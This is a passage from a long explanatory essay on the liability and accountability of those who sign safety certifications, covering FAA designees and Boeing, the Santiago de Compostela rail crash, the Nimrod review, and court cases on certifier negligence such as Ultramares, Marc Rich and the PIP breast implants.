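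In the instructions, the FAA expects companies that apply for an ODA to use far fewer individual designees for the same work. In an article that the consultancy JDA reprinted in *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, the travel writer Gary Leff took this to mean that the FAA was phasing DERs out. He argued that this would remove independent engineers that small firms rely on and extend the arrangement that failed at Boeing. His worry about small firms is reasonable, since few could run their own ODA. But the sentence he quotes is about companies that apply for an ODA, and the FAA's slides from two months earlier list new specialisms for DERs, such as human factors and cybersecurity. Consultant DERs may therefore become less common without disappearing.

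### Boeing's authority in 2026

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms at the end of production that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality (FAA, 2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks. Their findings were comparable over eight months, so the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026.

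Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing was a sensible test, because the FAA should have found more problems in its own weeks if Boeing's staff had been overlooking defects. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and its staff may be less careful when nobody is comparing them. The FAA will continue to inspect the factories. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years.

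A government signature did not guarantee safety either. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The jet was only a few months old, so the FAA had issued its airworthiness certificate. An inspector at the end of the production line cannot easily see whether a bolt is missing behind a finished cabin wall. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency then capped MAX production at 38 a month and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

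MCAS had a design problem, which had little to do with airworthiness certificates. The FAA has since become more cautious about approving designs. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, cockpit alerts and other novel or safety-critical areas.

### Who answers for a designee's mistake

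If an FAA engineer carelessly approves a dangerous part, the victims generally cannot sue the engineer, because federal law makes the government the defendant instead. Designees do the same work without this protection. The DER handbook says that they are not federal employees, that they are "subject to general tort law", and that the FAA cannot shelter them from the consequences of their findings. It advises company DERs to ask whether their employer would cover a claim.

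The government does not pay for their mistakes either. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence by its employees but not by its contractors. In *Charlima, Inc. v. United States* (1989), a company sued over the alleged negligence of a designee who had certified an aircraft as airworthy. A federal appeals court held that the designee was not a government employee because the FAA did not control the designee's day-to-day work. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Leone v. United States* (1990) about the private doctors who certify that pilots are fit to fly.

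In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court largely ruled out victims' claims against the FAA for relying on private engineers. A fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board. The claimants argued that the government should never have certified the aircraft, because its waste bin did not meet the fire rules. The regulator had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work. The Court held that how closely to check was a policy choice, and that the Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over such choices.

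Under these rulings, the FAA can delegate a finding without being liable for the designee's carelessness or, usually, for the decision to delegate. Victims can still sue the manufacturer. They can also try to sue the designee, but they would first have to show that someone who certifies an aircraft owes a duty to strangers.

In *Magnin v. Teledyne Continental Motors* (1996), the claimant sued an engine maker and one of its employees over a fatal crash. The employee had signed a certificate for the engine as an FAA designee. An appeals court let the defendants move the case from state to federal court because it found that the employee had acted under a federal officer. Boeing later made a similar argument about its own delegated authority, but another appeals court rejected it in *Lu Junhong v. Boeing Co.* (2015), reasoning that a company that certifies its own compliance is still just following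 the rules. Both decisions were about which court should hear the case, and neither settled what a careless designee owes.

Courts appear to have very rarely ordered an individual DER to pay for a careless finding. A claimant has little reason to pursue a salaried engineer when the manufacturer is also liable and has far more money. Prosecutions of designees usually concern dishonesty. In the late 1990s, for example, prosecutors won convictions over fraudulent tests at St. George Aviation, a Florida business where an FAA-designated examiner certified mechanics.

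### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX, had not signed a compliance finding on MCAS. He was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft and dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training. In March 2016, Forkner asked the FAA to agree that the manuals did not need to mention MCAS, which he described as operating only far outside normal flying conditions.

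When Forkner made that request, Boeing's engineers were already extending MCAS to low speeds. In November 2016, he saw it activate in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he then knew about the change and hid it from the FAA, which left MCAS out of its training report. They charged him with fraud in 2021. A judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours.

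The defence argued that the engineers had never told Forkner about the change, that the simulator had been faulty and that Boeing and the government wanted a scapegoat. His acquittal means that prosecutors could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had deliberately deceived the FAA for money, not that all of the defence's claims were true. It also shows how hard it is to blame one person when the relevant knowledge is spread across a company. The engineers who changed MCAS did not answer the FAA's questions about training, and Forkner had not designed the system.

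Boeing had settled its own criminal case in January 2021 for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In the settlement, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and no senior executive faced charges.

Jack Gillum, who sealed the Hyatt drawings, could not escape discipline by saying he had relied on others, because his seal gave him a duty to find out. Forkner had no such duty under the fraud laws, so ignorance was a complete defence. A unit member who had signed for MCAS in good faith would have been just as hard to prosecute. The FAA could have removed that person for carelessness alone, but only if it had discovered what they had overlooked.

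## How rail assessors and safety-case reviewers give an opinion without approving

An FAA designee's signature can count as the regulator's approval of a design, but European railways separate expert opinion from approval. A railway company that wants to make a significant change must get a report from an independent assessment body on how the company managed the risks. The company then decides whether the change is safe enough to go ahead.

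The procedure comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, which covers changes to equipment, operations and organisation. In the regulation, the "proposer" is the company making the change, usually a train operator or the infrastructure manager (the company that runs the tracks and signals).

### How the proposer analyses the risks

An infrastructure manager that wants to replace the staff at a busy level crossing with automatic barriers must first decide whether the change is significant, unless national rules settle the matter. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the equipment is, and whether it could monitor the barriers and go back to the old arrangement. It must also count recent smaller changes to the crossing, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by splitting a big change into pieces. If it decides that the change affects safety but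 isn't significant, it only has to keep a record of its reasons. Using an assessor takes time and money, so the company is tempted to decide that the change isn't significant.

If the change is significant, a competent team records every reasonably foreseeable hazard and who must control each one. The proposer can then show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, such as an established standard for detecting cars stuck between the barriers. Alternatively, it can compare the crossing with a similar one that has a good record under similar conditions, or estimate the risk directly.

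A 2015 amendment set numerical targets for some failures of technical equipment. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure will happen at most once in a billion operating hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous use. For an accident likely to affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours, or about once in 1,140 years. The proposer must also show that it controlled design mistakes through good engineering processes. These targets do not cover human error, because the regulation excludes operators and their actions from its definition of a technical system.

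The company installing the barriers can't control how fast trains approach, so it may need to pass that hazard to the train operator. Under the regulation, the hazard counts as controlled only once the operator has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution. Without this rule, a supplier could write "drivers must slow down" in an appendix and treat the hazard as controlled.

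### What the assessor reports and who decides

The proposer normally appoints the assessment body, and should do so early. The body can be part of the proposer's own organisation if it is independent enough to qualify. It studies the proposer's documents, examines the processes for managing safety and quality, and checks whether people followed them. It cannot tell the proposer which of the three methods to use.

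The assessor writes a safety assessment report, which must identify the assessor and include its plan, the scope and limits of its work, what it did to check compliance, any breaches it found, its recommendations and its conclusions. The European Commission defines the assessor's task as judging, on evidence, whether the system is suitable to meet its safety requirements. So the assessor does more than check paperwork, but it doesn't decide whether the railway should accept the remaining risk.

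The proposer makes that decision. It chooses "if and how" to take the report into account, and must justify and document its disagreement with any part of it. It then issues a written declaration that "all identified hazards and associated risks are controlled to an acceptable level". The declaration covers only the hazards the proposer identified, though the proposer has a separate duty to look for every reasonably foreseeable hazard.

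An assessor who thinks the barriers are dangerous has no veto. The infrastructure manager can reject the criticism, write down why and sign the declaration. But the criticism stays on file, where a regulator or a court can find it. If two companies involved in the change disagree, the proposer has to find a solution.

Where new equipment also needs official authorisation, the national safety authority must accept the declaration. It can demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Another assessor cannot reopen the report when the same system is used elsewhere under the same conditions. These rules save companies from proving the same thing repeatedly, but they also make the report more influential than the word "opinion" suggests, because a mistake in it may never get a second review.

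The regulation does not specify which individual must sign the assessor's report or the company's declaration. Assessors must meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, which requires an authorised person to sign or otherwise approve each inspection report. That person usually signs for the organisation and, unlike an American engineer who seals a document, does not put a personal licence at risk.

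The same standard requires an inspection body to have adequate cover for its liabilities, such as insurance or reserves. Neither the standard nor the regulation sets a minimum sum. If the proposer doesn't need other countries to recognise the assessment, the national safety authority can agree to relax any of the standard's requirements except those on competence, independence and impartiality. The liability requirement seems to be among those it can relax. The regulation leaves the question of who owes damages after an accident to national law.

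Britain has kept its own version of the European Commission's regulation since the end of 2020 and can amend it separately. The division of work between proposer and assessor is the same, but EU authorities no longer have to accept a British assessor's accreditation, because that duty covers only accreditation from member states. A British assessor's report on a new train may therefore not be enough for the authorities in France.

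### The unprotected curve at Santiago de Compostela

On 24 July 2013, a high-speed train from Madrid derailed on a curve at Angrois, just outside Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain. A local investigating court counted 80 dead and 144 injured in the Xulgado de Instrución N. 3 de Santiago de Compostela's *Auto* (2018), the order that sent the case towards trial, though the later convictions were for 79 deaths and 143 injuries.

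The train had run for 78 kilometres at about 200 km/h when the conductor phoned the driver, Francisco Garzón. They talked for 100 seconds, during which the train covered five and a half kilometres and passed the point where Garzón normally began to brake for a curve with an 80 km/h limit. Garzón used the emergency brake, but the train entered the curve at 191 km/h and derailed at 179 km/h.

Most of the line had ERTMS, a European system that brakes a train automatically if the driver exceeds the speed limit. The original plan extended it to kilometre 88, beyond the curve. Adif, the state company that manages Spain's railway infrastructure, changed the plan so that ERTMS ended near kilometre 80, about four kilometres before the curve. From there, trains relied on an older Spanish system called ASFA, which could stop a train that passed a red signal or went faster than 200 km/h but did not enforce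 the curve's 80 km/h limit.

A second change came in June 2012, when the train operator, Renfe, asked to switch off the ERTMS equipment on board this type of train. The equipment had been causing unplanned stops and delays, according to *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026), an article for the rail news site Trenvista. Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's director of traffic safety, agreed without a risk assessment.

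Cortabitarte had also signed the line's safety certificate on 7 December 2011, and two days later the line had its authorisation to open. The signalling contractors had already identified derailment as a hazard and proposed automatic braking as the remedy. They had also warned that under ASFA alone the risk would rest entirely on the driver, according to the Spanish news site Crónica Económica's account of the trial judgment.

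Ineco, a publicly owned engineering company, had also reviewed the project as an independent assessor. The Xulgado de Instrución N. 3 de Santiago de Compostela found no evidence that Ineco had checked whether Adif understood or accepted the hazards the contractors had passed to it, including derailment through human error. The court also found no safety case for the whole line, only one for its signalling and control system. The signalling contractors could say they had given a warning, and Ineco could say it had reviewed the signalling, but nobody seems to have made sure that Adif had a plan for a distracted driver at that curve.

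### How the courts treated the safety certificate

In July 2024, a judge in Santiago convicted both Garzón and Cortabitarte of gross negligence. She sentenced each to two and a half years in prison and banned them from their professions for a further four and a half, as the trade magazine Railvolution reported in *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024). The insurers of Renfe and Adif were to pay the victims more than €25 million.

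The certificate was central to the case against Cortabitarte. The judge reasoned that it had allowed the ministry to authorise the line even though Adif had never evaluated the risk of relying on ASFA. She also reasoned that guaranteeing safe operation was Cortabitarte's job, and that a person in that post who certified a line as safe had a duty to find out whether it was.

The provincial court in A Coruña acquitted him in January 2026 by two judges to one, and upheld Garzón's conviction. *Trece años después de Angrois, el caso sigue pendiente del Constitucional* (Reinero, 2026) reports that the court changed none of the facts the trial judge had found proved. Bustos summarises the majority's three reasons. No Spanish or European rule in 2011 clearly required an extra risk study. The prosecution had not proved with near certainty that a study would have led Adif to extend automatic braking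 and so prevented the crash. And the judges thought it unfair to assess a 2011 decision with knowledge of the 2013 crash.

The second reason is the most persuasive. Cortabitarte might have commissioned a study, read that the driver was the only safeguard, and accepted the risk, as railways routinely did at the time. After the accident, Adif identified more than 300 places on its network where the speed limit changed sharply, according to Railvolution. It is hard to be nearly certain that one more study would have changed such a common practice.

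The hindsight argument is weaker because the contractors had identified the hazard before the line opened, so people could have asked what Adif had done about their warning without knowing about the crash.

The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, rejected the first reason. She argued that European technical standards did require Adif to evaluate the risks before opening the line, and that Cortabitarte had signed the certificate without checking that the line complied. Whether an official went to prison therefore depended on how judges read engineering standards more than a decade later. The prosecutors began the trial seeking the same conviction for both men but ended it supporting Cortabitarte's acquittal, according to Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026).

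The acquittal does not show that the certificate was sound. The majority accepted that the rules had left the line exposed to a driver's lapse of attention. Unlike the Missouri board in the Hyatt case, the Spanish prosecutors had to prove causation as well as a specific legal duty. Criminal courts are poorly suited to enforcing a certificate when its signatory was never told precisely what to verify.

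Investigators initially placed dozens of Adif's managers and technicians under suspicion, but only Cortabitarte came to trial. Several judges complained that the company's complicated structure and the fragmented rules made it hard to establish who was responsible, according to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026). The appeal also freed Adif's insurer from paying. Renfe's insurer now owes more than €22 million, according to Bustos's *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash* (2026).

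No ordinary appeal remains. For now, the only person convicted is the driver, Garzón, who had no say in how the railway protected the curve. He and the victims have gone to Spain's Constitutional Court, and he has asked the government for a pardon. In September 2026, the judge supported a partial pardon, according to RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026).

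### The safety case for the Nimrod

In Spain, the assessor's review seems to have missed a gap between organisations. In Britain, an independent adviser endorsed a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel probably ignited on a very hot air duct beside a fuel tank. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

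The danger had existed for decades, and came from the Nimrod's original duct and two later modifications, one of which allowed the aircraft to refuel in flight. Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence had a safety case prepared for the aircraft, which should have been the best chance to find the problem. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

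In the first two stages of the work, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified the hazards and was supposed to assess them. When it handed the work over in 2004, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open", meaning somebody still had to deal with them, and about 30 per cent had no risk classification. The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

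The customer was the ministry's Nimrod project team, which had left the task to a relatively junior person. The team accepted BAE's work without reading its reports carefully. It then dealt with the open hazards itself and classed the risk of fire from the duct as "tolerable".

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser responsible for catching such mistakes, but it never established exactly what its role was. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry accepted BAE's work, and that person asked no useful questions. QinetiQ then endorsed the work, although nobody at the company had read any of BAE's reports.

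Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for some thirty years. People who already believe a conclusion have little reason to examine the argument for it closely. Each organisation could also rely on the others. BAE had a customer and an adviser to check its work, the project team had BAE's expertise and QinetiQ's endorsement, and QinetiQ, which did not open BAE's reports, could trust BAE's reputation as a manufacturer.

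### Why the review named ten people

Haddon-Cave criticised BAE and QinetiQ by name, along with ten individuals. Two were very senior officers in charge of military logistics, three worked in the project team, three at BAE and two at QinetiQ. He named people only where he thought their conduct had fallen well below what was reasonable to expect from someone in their position. He essentially argued that organisations act through people, and that blaming "the system" alone would let those people escape a responsibility they had accepted with the job.

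Many safety specialists dislike this approach. Under international rules, investigators of civil air accidents aim to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame, partly so that witnesses will talk freely. An engineer who expects to be named may tell an inquiry less, or avoid writing down a doubt.

Naming people in a review can also be unfair. It may do lasting damage to their reputations without a trial, and they cannot appeal against the findings as a convicted person could. It can also distract readers from causes that none of them controlled, because newspapers can print ten names and photographs more easily than they can explain those causes. Haddon-Cave himself described years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry that had weakened its attention to airworthiness.

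These objections are stronger for some of the people named than for others. The case for naming an adviser who endorsed unread reports is fairly strong, because endorsing reports without reading them would have been wrong even if the aircraft had flown safely for another thirty years. The case is weaker for the two senior officers, whom Haddon-Cave criticised for pursuing savings and reorganisation at the expense of airworthiness. Setting a savings target is a legitimate part of running a large organisation and is only remotely connected to the condition of a particular duct. Yet naming only the junior staff would have been worse, since it would have implied that the people with the most power were least to blame.

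### Duty holders

Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to make clear in advance who was responsible for the safety of its aircraft. In 2010, it created the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator within the ministry, which introduced a system of duty holders.

There are three levels of duty holder. A delivery duty holder is typically the commander of a station or an aircraft force, an operating duty holder is a more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is usually the head of the service. Each is personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who cannot reduce a risk far enough must pass it up to the next level or stop the flying.

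Engineers still advise on whether the aircraft is airworthy, and contractors may write much of the safety case. But the person who accepts the risk now commands the people exposed to it and can ground the aircraft. This arrangement fixes one problem with naming people after an accident, because duty holders know before they take the post what they will answer for.

The system is limited because a commander depends on specialists to explain what might burn and why. A duty holder who had received the Nimrod safety case would have seen a manufacturer's work with an independent endorsement. Personal accountability would have helped only if it had made that officer ask whether anyone had read the reports. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written in-house, which would at least make that question easier to answer. He suggested calling them "risk cases"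 so that their writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

### What separating opinion from decision achieves

The strongest reason to separate opinion from approval is that experts can give bad news more freely when they don't have to decide what to do about it. A rail assessor can write that the evidence for the new barriers is inadequate without cancelling the project or explaining the delay to passengers. The assessor therefore has less reason to soften the finding, though it may still want the railway's business next year. If the assessor could also approve the design, the railway might ask it how to fix the problems, and it would then be judging its own advice.

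Separating the opinion from the approval also leaves the decision about acceptable risk with the organisation that runs the railway and can change it. The organisation can't transfer that responsibility by hiring a consultant.

Both sides can use the arrangement to avoid hard questions. The assessor can keep its scope narrow and say, accurately, that the dangerous curve lay outside it. The decision-maker can treat a favourable report as proof of safety and, after an accident, point out that independent experts raised no objection. The European rules require the company to explain in writing why it rejects an assessor's criticism, but this requirement doesn't cover points the assessor never raised.

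The safety assessment report offers some protection against this, because the assessor has to state the limits of its work and describe how it checked compliance. An adviser in QinetiQ's position would then have had to admit that it had not read BAE's reports, or lie about it. Anyone who read the report before signing the declaration could also see that the scope was narrow. At Santiago, that reader would have needed to notice that the assessor had reviewed the signalling and then ask who had reviewed the rest of the line.

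## How a signatory can be held liable

A bad sign-off can lead to professional discipline, a claim for damages or a prosecution, each with its own rules. Spanish prosecutors took Andrés Cortabitarte to trial over a safety certificate. Missouri's licensing board could only take away the Hyatt engineers' licences, but it did not have to prove that their carelessness had caused the collapse.

| | Professional discipline | Civil damages | Criminal prosecution |
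|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A licensing board, often after a complaint | Someone who has suffered a loss | A public prosecutor |
| What they must prove | A breach of professional duty, even if nobody came to harm | Duty, breach, causation and loss | An offence, usually involving dishonesty or extreme carelessness |
| How convincingly | Usually that it is more likely than not, though some US states ask for more | That it is more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
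| Usual sanction | Reprimand, fine, or suspension or loss of the licence | Money, mostly from an employer or insurer | Fine, probation or prison |
| How often | The most common route against individual licensed engineers | Common against firms, uncommon against employees | Rare |

### Professional discipline

Almost anyone can complain to a licensing board, including a client, a building official or a rival engineer. The board's staff investigate, and if they find a breach, they often offer the engineer a settlement instead of a hearing. Much of a typical American board's work concerns expired licences, missed training and plan stamping, and few of its cases involve a collapse.

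Discipline is the only one of the three routes designed to stop a careless engineer before someone gets hurt. But a licensing board cannot compensate victims, and it can discipline only licensed engineers. Most software engineers are unlicensed, so a board could do nothing if one of them signed a careless safety claim.

### Lenders who relied on an audit

A client who pays for a certificate can normally sue the certifier under their contract. The people most at risk from a bad certificate, such as pedestrians on a bridge, usually have no contract with the certifier, so they must first show that the certifier owed them a duty of care. A claim can fail at this point even if everyone accepts that the work was careless.

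The classic argument against such a duty comes from an accountancy case. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 numbered copies for Stern to show to banks and other lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent, and an employee had entered about $700,000 of fictitious sales in the ledger. Ultramares, a finance company that nobody had mentioned to the accountants, lent Stern money relying on the certificate and lost it when Stern went bankrupt.

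In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a jury awarded Ultramares about $188,000 for negligence, but New York's highest court set the award aside. Benjamin Cardozo (1931) accepted that the jury could find the audit careless. He worried, however, that a single slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the audit with an earlier case in which public weighers had certified the weight of some beans and given the buyer a copy. The weighers owed the buyer a duty because informing that buyer was the whole purpose of the certificate.

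Cardozo's limit protects only honest mistakes. He ordered a new trial for fraud because the accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. If they had never checked, they had claimed knowledge they did not have, and believing the statement would be no excuse. He wrote that an expert opinion could also be fraudulent if its grounds were so flimsy that the expert could not have genuinely held it. Lenders could therefore sue if nobody had really carried out the audit, but not if it had merely been careless. An adviser who endorsed reports without opening them, as QinetiQ did for the Nimrod, might be liable for fraud under this rule.

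### People who suffer an injury

American courts are more willing to hold certifiers liable when someone is hurt than when the only loss is money, as it was for Ultramares. Cardozo accepted that a careless manufacturer could owe a duty to a stranger injured by its product. Many American courts use section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Kansas has adopted the section, and the Kansas Courts' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS* quotes it.

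Section 324A covers anyone who agrees to provide a service to a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect someone else. Anyone who does this work without reasonable care is liable for physical harm to that other person if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that the client owed to the injured person, or if the harm occurred because the client or the injured person relied on them.

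Suppose a town hires an engineer to inspect a footbridge every two years and stops doing its own inspections. The engineer misses a cracked weld, the deck drops, and a pedestrian breaks a leg. The engineer can be liable to the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian has never heard of them, because the town relied on the inspections. Another ground for liability is that the engineer had taken over a duty the town owed to people crossing the bridge.

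The pedestrian would still have to show that the engineer had agreed to do something for the public's protection. Midpage's *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* summarises a claim against engineers who tested emissions from a beryllium plant in Pennsylvania, found that they exceeded federal limits and told only the plant's owners. A neighbour with a lung disease caused by beryllium sued the engineers under section 324A, but the trial court ruled in their favour. A specialist hired to take a measurement may therefore owe the neighbours nothing, even if the result is alarming. The law is less settled for general safety advisers. When a client's workers sued one, the California Court of Appeal noted that the state's supreme court had never applied section 324A to a safety consultant.

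A certifier can also owe a duty to people who buy a product because of its endorsement. In 1966 a Californian named Hanberry bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine owned by the Hearst Corporation. She slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The magazine had told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones".

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp*, Judge Ault (1969) held that Hearst had lent its reputation for profit to the shoes that carried its seal, and so had to take ordinary care in deciding what to endorse. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was just an opinion. The court replied that Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner with special knowledge, so it could be liable for a careless opinion as well as a careless statement of fact. But the court refused to make Hearst strictly liable,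 because the seal implied at most that someone had tested samples of the shoe, and a tester of samples should not be liable for a manufacturing defect in one pair.

*Hanberry* is often cited, but its practical effect has been small. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, and Hanberry would still have had to prove that Hearst had been careless. Eighteen years later, in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal described *Hanberry* as the only reported Californian decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its pages. *Hanberry* also helps only people who suffer physical harm. The law firm Severson describes a shopper who could not rely on it to challenge an allegedly false certificate that some chickens had been humanely raised, because the shopper had suffered no physical injury.

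### A ship and a light aircraft

English judges have reached opposite conclusions about liability in two cases that look alike. In each, a surveyor or inspector said that a damaged or defective craft was fit to travel when it was not.

The first case concerned the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship whose hull cracked on a voyage from South America in February 1986. To get affordable insurance, ships need a certificate from a classification society, a private body that sets construction standards and inspects ships against them. The surveyor from this ship's society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), initially recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have required the owners to unload the cargo. They objected, and the surveyor agreed to temporary repairs instead. The ship sailed on 2 March, the new welds cracked the next day, and it sank on 9 March. Nobody died, but cargo worth more than $6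 million was lost. Because maritime law capped the shipowners' liability, the cargo owners got only about $500,000 from them and pursued NKK for the rest.

In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords rejected the claim by four to one, even though the judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that this had sunk the ship. English courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship (known as proximity), and whether imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Both sides agreed that the harm was foreseeable, and Lord Steyn was willing to assume proximity, but he thought a duty would be unfair.

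Lord Steyn's main reason was that the shipping industry had already decided how to share such losses. International rules capped what shipowners paid, and cargo owners insured themselves for the rest. If cargo owners could sue classification societies, the societies would pass the cost on to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of the cap. He also pointed out that NKK was a non-profit body that carried out about 14,500 surveys a year to promote safety at sea. He feared that such societies would become defensive and might refuse to survey the ships that most needed surveying.

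Lord Lloyd dissented, as he thought this was an ordinary negligence case. The surveyor knew that the cargo was on board and would be lost if the ship sank. He called the predictions about shipowners "mere guess work" because nobody had produced evidence about the cost of insurance or who would bear it. He was right about the evidence, and the majority's argument depends heavily on those predictions.

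In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured when a light aircraft crashed because its propeller did not match its gearbox. An inspector from the Popular Flying Association, which did this work for Britain's aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association both owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse said that *Marc Rich* was irrelevant to personal injury claims that fell within established principles.

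The difference is better explained by what the victims had lost and what other protection they had than by how much control the signatory had. The cargo owners were businesses that had lost insurable goods, and an established system already shared out the loss. The passenger had been injured, and the court thought that denying him a claim would leave a gap in the law. If a sailor had drowned on the *Nicholas H*, his family would probably have had a better claim against NKK than the cargo owners did. Control differed little between the two cases. The aircraft could not legally have taken off without the certificate, but NKK's surveyor had nearly as much control, and Lord Steyn himself accepted that the society decided in practice whether a damaged ship could finish its voyage.

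When a report is only one influence on other people's decisions, liability depends on how much control the person who wrote it had. In 1992 the British Geological Survey reported on well water in Bangladesh. It had tested for 31 elements but not for arsenic, which turned out to contaminate millions of the country's wells. A man who said the water had poisoned him sued the survey's parent body, claiming that the report had led the health authorities to think the wells were safe. The House of Lords called the claim hopeless. Nobody had asked the survey whether the water was fit to drink, and its report listed exactly what it had tested for, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Casemine's *Sutradhar v. Natural Environment Research Council* explains that the judges distinguished *Perrett* because the aircraft inspector had controlled whether the aircraft flew. In a note in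 the ODG archive, the lawyer Andrew Tettenborn compared the survey to someone who writes a careless textbook.

An expert can therefore reduce the risk of being sued by stating precisely what they examined. This is fair to a scientist who is asked a narrow question, but it does little to protect the public if nobody answers the broader one, as seems to have happened before the Santiago crash.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

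Courts in several European countries have considered whether a certifier was liable for faulty breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had certified that they met European safety rules. The broadcaster DW reported in *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected. Because PIP had gone out of business, many of the women and companies that had distributed the implants sued TÜV instead.

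TÜV replied that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, and that PIP's fraud was undetectable. In 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice largely accepted the first argument in the case of a German woman who sought €40,000. It ruled that a certifier had no general duty to examine the devices, make surprise visits or check the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence of a problem had to act on it, and national courts could decide whether patients could claim damages if it did not.

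A French court found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it two years later, which meant hundreds of women would have to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In separate proceedings in January 2017, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, or €60 million in all. France's highest civil court then reopened the claims that had failed on appeal, Medical Xpress (2018) reported.

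Two appeal courts ruled against TÜV in 2021. The court in Aix-en-Provence said TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). This criticism is persuasive because an inspector could have spotted the mismatch on paper without cutting open an implant. The Paris court also found negligence and said about 2,700 women were due compensation, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). But the court dismissed the claims of many others, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

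The French appeal courts reached such different results that both sides went back to the highest court. The court issued four decisions on 25 May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). That was nearly ten years after the first finding against TÜV.

German courts have unanimously ruled the other way. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV reports that by the time the last German claim failed that year, it had won more than 240 decisions from 37 regional and higher regional courts, as well as one from the Federal Court of Justice. It adds that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. TÜV has an interest in presenting the record this way, but the contrast with France is real. The implants and the certificates were the same, so a victim's chance of compensation depended largely on where she could sue.

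### When the firm cannot pay

Claimants usually sue the organisation that issued a certificate, but if it has failed, they may turn to the person who signed.

Babb, the defendant in the English case *Merrett v. Babb* (2001), was a surveyor employed by a small firm. In 1992 he valued a house for a mortgage lender and signed the report. The buyer, Merrett, relied on the valuation and later discovered defects that he should have mentioned. By the time she sued, the firm's owner was bankrupt and the firm's insurance no longer covered the claim. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that Babb had to pay the damages of about £14,500 himself.

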